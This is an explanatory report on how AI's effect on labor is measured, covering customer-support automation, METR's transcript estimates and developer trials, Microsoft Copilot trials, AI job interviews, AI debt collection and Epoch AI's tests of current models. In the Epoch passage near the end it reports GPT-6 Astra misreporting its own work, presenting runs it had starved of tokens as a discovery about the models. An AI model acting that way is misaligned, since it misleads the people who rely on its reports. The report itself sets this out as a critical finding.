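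Automation rates don't measure quality, so it has to be measured separately. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an AI agent for a support chat that automated between 84% and 88% of its work on an average day in the weeks after launch. The paper also reports an expert review of 747 interactions from an earlier test, in which 9.3% of the agent's interactions contained at least one error in how it had understood or met the customer's needs. That was a large improvement on the control group's 25.9%, and a separate review put the critical error rate at only 0.7%.

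Contacts that reach a person also differ in how much work they leave for staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, tracked how often customers came back after a chat. When staff took over because a question was beyond the AI, customers returned no more often than after chats that people had handled throughout. When staff took over because the customer was frustrated, the return rate was 6 percentage points higher and the chats were longer. Both kinds of takeover lower the containment rate by the same amount.

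Some organizations expand such services without measuring any of this. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that audits the US tax agency, found that the agency had extended the chat service in its debt-collection arm with no performance measures. The agency's reports showed one employee handling 603 live chats at the same time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the agency, argues that the agency's service measures must capture whether the taxpayer's problem was resolved, not only whether the taxpayer reached a person or a bot.

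### Estimating hours from transcripts

Message counts don't measure time, but a full transcript shows what an employee asked for and what the AI delivered, so a reader can guess how long the work would have taken by hand. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an attempt to make such estimates on a larger scale. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

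Deng estimated each person's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if several agents were running. A language model then read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. Deng told it to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for time spent setting up the agents. The time savings factor, which is the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it, ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people.

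Deng treats these figures as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became. People often use AI for things they would never have done by hand, such as building a convenient tool that nobody needed. In one check, a staff member said that 3.5 of 8 tasks would not have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Transcripts also exclude everything people did without the agent, including tasks they expected it to fail at.

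How long the work would take without AI is a guess. Deng could compare the model's guesses with only 34 human estimates. The model's guesses were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates. Most were too high, partly because employees specialize and do their own kind of work faster than a generic experienced engineer would.

A worked example shows how quickly the saving can shrink. An engineer spends four hours with an agent and four in meetings, and the model estimates that the agent session produced 16 hours of work. The factor is 4, and the apparent saving is 12 hours. Over the full day, the engineer has done 20 hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5. If half of those 16 hours went on things nobody would otherwise have built, the agent has replaced only eight hours of work, and the saving is four hours. If the model's estimates were also 50% too high, the agent has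 replaced about 5.3 hours, and the saving is about 1.3. An hour spent reading the code after the session would use up most of that, and Deng's method would miss that hour because it counts only the periods in which somebody typed.

Parallel work makes the figures harder to interpret. The person with the highest factor kept more than two main agents running on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. One person can use two agents to finish two tasks in the same period, and the saving is real if the company needed both. Developers in METR's own randomized trial worked on one issue at a time, so its results may not include this gain. But running a second agent takes the engineer so little effort that the second task may have been hardly worth doing, and transcripts don't show whether it was needed.

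Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to finished work. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, about 1% of working days in the second half of 2025 had an estimated total of more than 24 hours of work, compared with 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

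The highest of the three models' estimates for the typical change was 2.5 times the lowest, so the level is very uncertain. The rise between the two periods is more convincing, because a model that always overestimates would have done so in both. It could still mislead if engineers now accept longer code for the same purpose. Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on time saved, since without AI the engineers "would build less, or build differently". An employer could not have gotten 24 hours of work a day from one engineer without AI, and would have had to hire more people or leave some of the work undone. AI replaces human labor only where the company would have hired.

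### Asking workers

Workers know whether their work was worth doing, which transcripts don't show. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, separately, how much more useful their work was with AI to themselves, their team or their leadership. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

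The survey team had expected a gap of this kind. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days and report an enormous gain in speed, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

One of the value questions asks how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, which is close to a question about headcount. A staffing plan would differ greatly depending on whether it used speed or value. An employer that wanted only the old output would need three or four of its ten people if they really worked three times as fast, but five to seven if their work became 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

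The answers may overstate the gains. METR recruited partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its early-2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

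Even accurate self-reports of time saved don't show how workers used that time. Research that Henseke cites found that workers in Denmark mostly spent it on other tasks.

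## Trials that gave staff an assistant

Trials can measure how much time an assistant saves instead of relying on workers' guesses. In the studies below, employers or researchers gave an assistant to only some workers or allowed it for only some tasks. None of the studies cut jobs as part of its design.

### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support staff at a company that introduced a chat assistant in stages. They used difference-in-differences to compare staff who already had the assistant with those who did not yet have it.

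The assistant raised the number of issues staff resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff became faster and better. The gain for novices was 34%, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The most experienced and skilled staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Resolving 15% more issues per hour means 13% fewer hours if the number of issues stays the same. Another employer can't assume the same 13% for its own call center, because the average gain depends on who works there. Suppose novices resolve 34% more issues per hour and everyone else 5% more. A center where 40% of staff are novices would gain about 17%, but one where 10% are novices would gain about 8%. The researchers' evidence suggests that the assistant worked by passing on the habits of the best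 staff to the others. An employer that let its veterans go because novices now performed nearly as well might lose the people whose work the assistant had learned from.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Alibaba, which employs two of the six researchers. The company randomly chose which of its chat staff would get an assistant, whereas in the separate Alibaba experiment on repeat contacts described earlier, the AI answered customers itself. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a reply proposing a solution, which staff could send, edit or ignore. The staff handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, usually after a simpler chatbot had failed to settle the matter.

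Alibaba staff with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same issue within three days. If the company had measured only speed and ratings, it would have missed that the assistant was not solving more problems.

Among the fifth of staff with the highest ratings before the trial, ratings fell with the assistant and more customers got in touch again. Alibaba's staff handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply in its later stages. The researchers suggest that the tool disrupted a routine that already worked.

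When staff handle several chats at once, shortening one chat saves less labor. If someone has three chats open, taking a minute off one of them frees roughly 20 seconds of that person's time. So a staffing formula that assumes each person handles one call at a time would overstate the savings from shorter chats.

### Email, meetings and documents

Support staff do similar work all day, and their employers already count it. Most office jobs are more varied. The largest trial covering such jobs tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Microsoft's email, meeting and word-processing programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms, but the researchers had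 full discretion over the results.

Microsoft was then selling each firm at most 300 licenses. Firms recruited at least two workers for every license in the trial and chose who got one by lottery. For six months Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent in each program, but the researchers could not see what anyone wrote.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a Copilot license reduced this by 1.3 hours, and people replied to about as many conversations as before. They appear to have done the same amount of email work in less time. However, the measure included only time spent reading in Outlook, the email program, so it may have missed time spent reading summaries in Copilot's separate chat window.

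Other work changed little. People used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it takes notes and writes summaries, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They also finished about the same number of documents. There was some sign that they finished co-written documents faster.

One explanation is that better notes made meetings more useful, so people held more of them and used up any time saved. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found as many firms where meeting time rose significantly as firms where it fell. Dillon and colleagues think coordination matters more. A worker can decide alone how to deal with an inbox, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The researchers would have expected the kinds of meeting people attended to change if people had been using meetings differently, and they saw little sign of that.

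The trial could not test the coordination argument well, because the median worker had only one close colleague with a license. Results were not clearly different for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group an average of only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot. In interviews that Anthropic published in November 2026, people at companies using Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI, which fits the argument. A trial that gives licenses to scattered individuals by lottery can't reproduce that kind of change.

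### Access and use

An assistant can save time only if people use it, and the average worker with a Copilot license used it in 41% of weeks. One in ten never used it. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and the firm people worked for predicted their use better than how they had worked before the trial.

Researchers therefore report two estimates. The access effect, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference between everyone who won the lottery and everyone who lost it, whether or not they used the tool. The user effect is the estimated effect of the tool on people who started using it because they got a license.

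Researchers can't find the user effect by comparing users with non-users, because people who take up a new tool may already be better organized or have more email. Instead, they divide the access effect by the share of people who became users because of the lottery. In the Copilot trial, 100 licenses saved 129 hours of email a week. The published estimates imply that they also added about 36 regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Dividing 129 by 36 gives about 3.6 hours a week for each added user.

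This method credits the whole saving to regular users. If the other 64 people saved half an hour each through occasional use, they would account for 32 of the 129 hours, and the regular users would have saved about 2.7 hours each. The result depends heavily on who counts as a user, so different versions of the same study give different figures.

| Version | Who counts as a user | Access effect, hours a week | User effect, hours a week |
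|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft, 2025 | Workers who used the tool | 1.4 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Workers who used it in at least half of the weeks | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 2026 revision | The 80% of license holders who used it in the second half of the trial | 1.4 | 2 |

The 1.4-hour and 3-hour figures come from the early draft, which covered 6,000 workers. The 2026 figures come from Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*, a summary of the updated paper. The access effect barely changes between versions, but the user effect varies from 2 to 3.6 hours.

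An employer deciding how many licenses to buy or how many staff it needs should start from the access effect, because it includes employees who don't use the tool. Multiplying the May 2025 user effect by 100 employees gives 356 hours, or about nine full-time posts. The access effect gives 129 hours, or about three posts. The access effect could grow if more people adopt the tool, and *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests the long-run effect may lie between the two. An employer that expects this growth would have to check that it happens.

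### Why scattered savings free no post

If 100 people each save 1.4 hours of a 40-hour week, they save 140 hours in total, or 3.5 full-time equivalents. But none of the 100 has become unnecessary, because each still has 38.6 hours of work a week.

If the company cuts three posts anyway, the 97 remaining staff have to take on about 116 hours of work a week, or about 1.2 hours each. That is less than the 1.4 hours each has saved, so in theory they have time for it. In practice, the company would have to divide three jobs into 97 pieces and find people able to do each one. The saved time is also hard to use, since 1.4 hours a week is about 17 minutes a day, probably in gaps between other tasks.

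An employer can more easily do without a post when staff do the same work and can cover for one another. If each person saves 1.4 hours a week, it takes 29 people to save about 40 hours, or one full-time week. A team of 30 answering a shared mailbox might therefore manage with 29. A company with ten departments of ten people would save only 14 hours a week in each, and its accountants can't take over the lawyers' remaining work.

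In the May 2025 version of the study, about 0.3 of the 1.3 hours saved came from email that people would otherwise have done outside their regular hours. The employer probably wasn't paying salaried staff extra for that time, so saving it can't reduce payroll. Leaving it out lowers the saving for 100 people from 3.2 FTE to about 2.5.

Workers can still benefit. Those with a license gained about 1.4 hours a week of uninterrupted time, which the researchers defined as stretches of at least half an hour in the working day with no email activity. This gain partly reflects the drop in email, and the trial did not measure whether people used the time well. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) offers limited evidence on this from more recent Microsoft data at several large companies. People who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their activity in programs such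 as Word by 21% and in communication programs by 7%, relative to a comparison group. The data count actions in the software rather than finished work, and AI use was not randomly assigned, so people may have turned to AI because they had more documents to write.

A manager can use time savings spread across a team to reduce staff gradually, by not replacing someone who resigns and asking a team with spare time to take on the work. Whether the team copes depends on how much of the time saving is real and whether its members can do the job of the person who left.

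### Developers and the tasks they held back

Early trials with programmers found much larger gains. Developers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished a set programming task about 56% faster than those without it, according to the review in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Later trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers got most of that gain, and senior developers who knew their code well got little or none.

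METR, the nonprofit that produced the transcript estimates described earlier, studied such senior developers. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 with experienced contributors to open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, and the developers recorded their time.

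Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI was making them faster. METR (2025) suspected that the slowdown might not hold more widely, and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson.

A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. METR believes the true time saving was larger, because the trial increasingly missed the developers and tasks that AI helped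 most.

More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

As a made-up example using that developer's figures, suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer never submits the tenth task, the trial can measure only the 10% saving on the other nine. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit. The estimate would be correct for those nine tasks but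 a poor guide to the developer's whole workload.

Other problems arose after the draw. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the lottery had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, working by hand would look quicker than it was, which would also hide part of AI's benefit. Developers using agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to report how long each task had taken. This problem is probably common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away some developers who would have accepted the conditions at the old rate.

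How much the missing tasks lower the estimate depends on how well developers can predict when AI will help, and in the first trial they predicted this badly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested this with METR's public data. AI reduced task times by 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, but the tasks they were most hopeful about did not show very large savings.

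TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases observed. This gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favored a large effect and did not calculate confidence intervals, so 20% is not a best guess. The unseen tasks could also differ from anything in the data. Still, a 20% saving is far below the threefold speedup that technical workers reported in METR's survey in early 2026, and better tools are unlikely to explain all of that gap.

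METR lists six ways forward:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more people to follow the rules.
- Records of real use, including transcripts, avoid asking anyone to give up AI, but leave researchers to guess how long the work would have taken without it.
- Better questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could make self-reports more useful.
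- Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones they want AI for, at the cost of testing work that they did not choose.
- Tests of agents working alone measure what the software can do without involving a developer.
- Lotteries over developers, so that each one uses AI for everything or for nothing, reduce the selection of tasks. They make it harder to recruit developers, however, and need more of them to detect the same effect.

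Selection can also make a tool look better than it is. The Copilot trial included firms that wanted to be early adopters, and those firms may have recruited workers who were keen to try the tool. The same bias arises when researchers compare companies that chose to adopt AI with those that did not.

### Newer agents

Most of these results concern older tools. Agents may save more, but they may also move work onto colleagues. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company's rollout of AI coding tools under an order to double output. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using the tools, and about one and a half times as much at the level of use the study observed. Developers chose when to start, so those figures may partly reflect who started first. Demand for code review also outgrew the time people had for it.

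Code review can bias a trial because an assistant can create extra work for people who don't have it. Suppose half of a team gets an agent and produces twice as much code, and the other half has to review it. The reviewers will get less of their own work done, so the gap between the groups will widen and the agent will look better than it is. Randomly assigning whole teams would avoid most of this bias, provided that teams review their own code.

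*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed engineers, who described much of their agent use as work outside their usual tasks or work they would otherwise have put off. Asked what had made them lose time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or low-quality output, and 18% described checking it. The question about hours saved covered only respondents' own use of the tool, so it left out time spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI.

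Researchers have registered trials that could provide stronger evidence. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, led from Harvard Business School, was scheduled for February 2026 at a large company. It compares agents built with local knowledge, an agent built centrally and the standard version of Microsoft's Copilot. *Creating AI Coworkers* began in July 2026 at a large consulting firm and is due to run for a year. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half receive recognition for doing so. Recognition may lead people to build more agents, but a difference between the groups would measure the effect of the recognition, not of the agents alone.

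### From assistance to substitution

A trial in which all the workers stay can show that an assistant makes them faster or that a group produces more. It can't by itself show substitution, because nobody's paid hours fall, so it doesn't test whether fewer hours would produce the same output. The Copilot trial came close for one task, since people answered as much email in less time. But it didn't track what they did with the time saved, and the two groups kept working alongside each other for the same employers.

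A smaller team might not reproduce a trial's result. People who leave take knowledge with them, and those who remain have less spare time to cover busy days or sick colleagues. A worker who used saved time to check drafts more carefully may stop after taking on a departed colleague's work. A smaller team might also do better than the trial suggests if losing a post forces it to drop meetings and reports that nobody needed.

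An employer could test whether an assistant replaces staff by randomizing staffing as well as software. If it had 60 similar teams of ten, it could give the assistant to 30 randomly chosen teams and leave the next vacancy in each unfilled, while the other 30 kept ten people and worked without it. After a year it could compare output, errors, backlogs and overtime, and use a labor account to include the hours of anyone outside the teams who checked or repaired their work. If the nine-person teams matched the others on all of these, the assistant would have replaced one post in ten. If they kept up only by working overtime, it would have replaced less than that.

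## Trials that put AI in the worker's place

Without varying the number of staff, an employer can still test substitution by having AI do a whole task in some cases and people do it in others, then comparing the results. Companies have done this with job interviews, debt collection calls and customer service chats. In all three, people still did part of the work, either judging what the AI produced or taking over when it got stuck.

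### Job interviews

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance, hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March 7 and June 7, 2025, an AI voice agent conducted most of its interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) covers the 70,884 applications from that period. The firm found 67,056 of them eligible, and a lottery assigned 40,103 to the AI and 13,557 to human recruiters. The other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

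The agent combined a language model with software that turns speech into text and text into speech. Each call opened with a statement that the interviewer was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Recruiters and the AI worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as work schedule, experience and career goals, and left room for follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviewed every applicant's interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job, so the AI replaced recruiters only in collecting the information.

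| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Were still in the job a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

Few of the firm's recruiters had predicted this. In a survey, 61% expected AI interviews to be worse than human ones, and only 15% expected them to lead to more offers.

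Recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, so they may have been more lenient toward people they had not met. Leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a lower standard would more likely have produced hires who dropped out sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of those the AI interviewed started work and 60% were still there after a month, against 69% and 57% of those interviewed by people. At the rates in the table, the firm would need about 2,170 applicants to get 100 hires who last a month if people did the interviews, and about 1,850 if the AI did.

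One possible reason is that the AI covered more topics. In the transcripts, half of its interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that it asked everyone much the same things but still followed up on individual answers. When 131 recruiters each run interviews in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' results come from the recruiter. The revised version also reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after interviews with recruiters. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study ended.

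Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on both tests than those who picked a person. If the firm had offered everyone a choice and then compared the two groups, this selection effect would have made the AI look worse than it was.

The AI also failed in ways a recruiter would not. About 7% of its interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. A firm that relied on the agent would need staff to handle some of these applicants, or it would lose them.

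It is harder to tell whether the AI saved recruiters any time. Shein (2025), in *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, reported that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as their own. The paper's figures are for elapsed days, not working hours, so they include any time an interview waited for review. Among remote applicants whom the firm eventually hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. The AI was available at any hour and reached applicants sooner, but its interviews then had to wait for a recruiter who knew nothing about the applicant, whereas a recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide at once. The median time from application to first day of work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it.

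Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in a low-wage country costs $2.48, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, the firm recovers the setup cost after 8,475 interviews. At the highest price, it never does. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs $6.37, the firm recovers the setup cost after 1,972 interviews at the lowest AI price.

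These estimates leave out the cost of extra reviewing. To judge an AI interview, a recruiter has to read the transcript or play the recording, and the median recording lasts 9.6 minutes. If the extra reviewing cost 48% as much as a human interview, even the cheapest AI would save nothing in the low-wage setting. The trial is therefore strong evidence that an AI can conduct these interviews at least as well as the firm's recruiters, but it doesn't show how many recruiters the firm could do without.

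### Debt collection

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to chase late payments. The AI could understand what borrowers said and reply aloud, but it used an earlier generation of technology. The company upgraded it five times during the study, and the biggest improvement came between August and October 2021, more than a year before companies began building assistants on today's kind of language model.

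Each month the company picked a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and split them in half at random. Through the fifth day, the AI called borrowers in one half and people called borrowers in the other. From the sixth day, people called everyone who still owed money. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount the company had recovered, counting later repayments slightly less because money received later is worth less.

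By the fifth day, the AI trailed human callers by 12 percentage points in the share of overdue payments repaid. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then nearly stopped shrinking. After a year, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment, even though only people had called them for more than eleven months. On 10 million yuan of overdue payments, a gap of 0.8 points is 80,000 yuan, which the lender would have to weigh against the wages it saved in the first five days.

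Poor human calls had shorter-lived effects than AI calls. When a borrower's first call came from an inexperienced caller or on a weekend, the company made up the shortfall within a few days. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. An evaluation that stopped at day 30 would have found the gap almost closed and missed these late payments.

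The company's own rules allowed another comparison, because it left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day at the latest. Someone who owes 310 yuan is probably much like someone who owes 290, so a jump in repayment at the threshold is likely to come from the change of caller. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. With the AI calling throughout, the company recovered less at every point in the following year. The gap peaked at 9 percentage points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year. It was wider for borrowers with low credit scores. This estimate holds only for debts close to 300 yuan.

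Choi and colleagues looked for the cause in the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI than on a human caller in the first ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter on average. They were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay the same day. Those who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to keep the promise. People may feel no obligation to a machine, and a more fluent AI would not necessarily change that. But the shorter calls also suggest that the AI of 2021 handled complicated conversations badly, and a current model would probably handle them better. The trial can't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be today.

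Human callers also phoned each borrower almost one more time per day than the AI did. The lender could have programmed the AI to call more often, so part of the overall gap came from how the lender used it.

When the company installed its best new version, the AI recovered 3 percentage points more by the fifth day. On the sixth day, human callers recovered 3 points less than before the upgrade, and the total hardly changed. The better AI had collected from the borrowers who were easiest to persuade, leaving the harder cases to staff. A manager who saw only one set of results would have concluded either that the upgrade had produced a gain or that staff were getting worse.

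After subtracting callers' salaries, Choi and colleagues found that the AI was still less cost-effective than people, except on smaller debts, where it matched them. They did not count recruitment, training or management, which would favor the AI, or the cost of developing it, which would favor people. On the smaller debts, the lender could reasonably prefer the AI even though it recovered less money, because its cheaper, slightly worse service was worth about as much to the company. This is not substitution in the strict sense, since output fell along with staff hours.

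### Customer service at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment on repeat contacts, described earlier, is closer to how companies now use AI in customer service, where the software answers first and a person steps in when needed. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, whose five researchers include one Alibaba employee, covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats on the shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Everyone worked as usual for the first two weeks. From August 15 to 31, 302 randomly chosen workers had an AI agent the company had built on a language model in May, while the other 345 answered every chat themselves.

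The AI agent could handle only standardized problems. Of all the chats, 5.8% qualified, and workers in the AI group handled the rest unaided. A worker was responsible for each chat the AI handled, and could watch the conversation and take over at any time. Monitoring software alerted the worker when a question went beyond the AI's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated.

The AI finished 35% of its chats with no human help. It handled only about 5.8% of the workload, so it finished roughly two of every 100 chats overall on its own. The researchers matched each AI-handled chat to a similar one that a person in the comparison group had handled from start to finish.

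| What happened in the chat | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Customers who came back within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | Perhaps 3 points fewer |
| Software flagged a question beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
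| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |

The paper gives changes in chat length as differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. For example, it reports the chats that the AI finished alone as 64.6% shorter, which is an actual fall of 48%.

If all these chats would have taken equally long without AI, the extra time in the other three rows would cancel most of the time saved in the first. The trial's main estimate, which compares workers' daily averages instead of matched chats, is more favorable to the AI. By that estimate, chats that qualified for the AI were 15% shorter overall. Neither figure measures labor, because a worker who takes over halfway did not type during the first half but may have been watching it, and the typical worker had about three chats open at once.

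Workers recovered well from technical failures but badly from customers' frustration, perhaps partly because they made less effort with frustrated customers. They sent those customers about nine messages after taking over, instead of ten. The researchers analyzed the chats and found that workers also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers gave up on conversations they thought they couldn't save. The alerts for frustration tended to come late in a chat, and workers who stepped in early on their own initiative lost less goodwill.

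This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the lottery decided only which workers had the AI, not which chats went wrong or when a person stepped in. A customer who got angry with the AI might also have gotten angry with a person, and the matching could not account for a customer's temper. Workers who stepped in early may have picked the chats they thought they could save. A company could test whether earlier takeovers help by varying the alert threshold at random.

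Customers also gave low ratings to chats that the AI finished alone, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers think the AI's manner was at fault rather than its answers. A company that cares mainly about solving the problem may accept the low ratings. Across all the chats that qualified for AI, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the data also fit a rise of about 5 points, and the increase was statistically significant when the researchers reran the analysis by hour instead of by day.

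The AI also had an indirect effect, or spillover, on chats it took no part in. In the 94.2% of chats that workers handled alone, workers who had the AI were 1.8% faster and earned ratings 0.09 points higher than those without it. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one, apparently because the AI was handling some of their other customers. These effects are small, but they apply to far more chats than the AI handled. Average chat length fell by about 3% overall, and by a rough calculation nearly two-thirds of that drop came from chats the AI had no part in.

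Alibaba could have had specialists supervise the AI while other workers handled everything else. The researchers think specialists would step in sooner, but would deal mostly with unhappy customers and slowly lose their knowledge of ordinary cases. The spillover would probably disappear too, since it depended on the same people doing both kinds of work.

### Current models on office work

The AI in these trials dates from 2021, 2024 and early 2025. The nearest equivalent for the models of late 2026 is a test by Epoch AI, the research group behind the Codex estimates described earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks like those Epoch's own staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark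 results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

This was a graded exam rather than a field trial. Nobody randomly assigned real work to models or staff, and the scores don't show how long a person would have needed to correct the output.

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders checked each piece of work against a list of what they would require from an employee, and the score is the share of those requirements that the model met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month.

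In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against taking 65% to mean that AI can do two-thirds of the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion would have believed it, so a reviewer has to check how the experiment was run, which takes much longer than reading the result.

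Epoch had already dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, and the group now partly automates this step in its daily work. A single task can therefore shift quickly from assistance to substitution once the output is reliable enough that nobody has to redo it. The designers still have their other work. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a more demanding graphic and gave it many examples of the house style to copy, the model crammed in too much information.

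The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a stricter test that uses freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. When the center first released the test, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, about double the rate of Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8. Newer models have come out since, so the current rate is probably higher.

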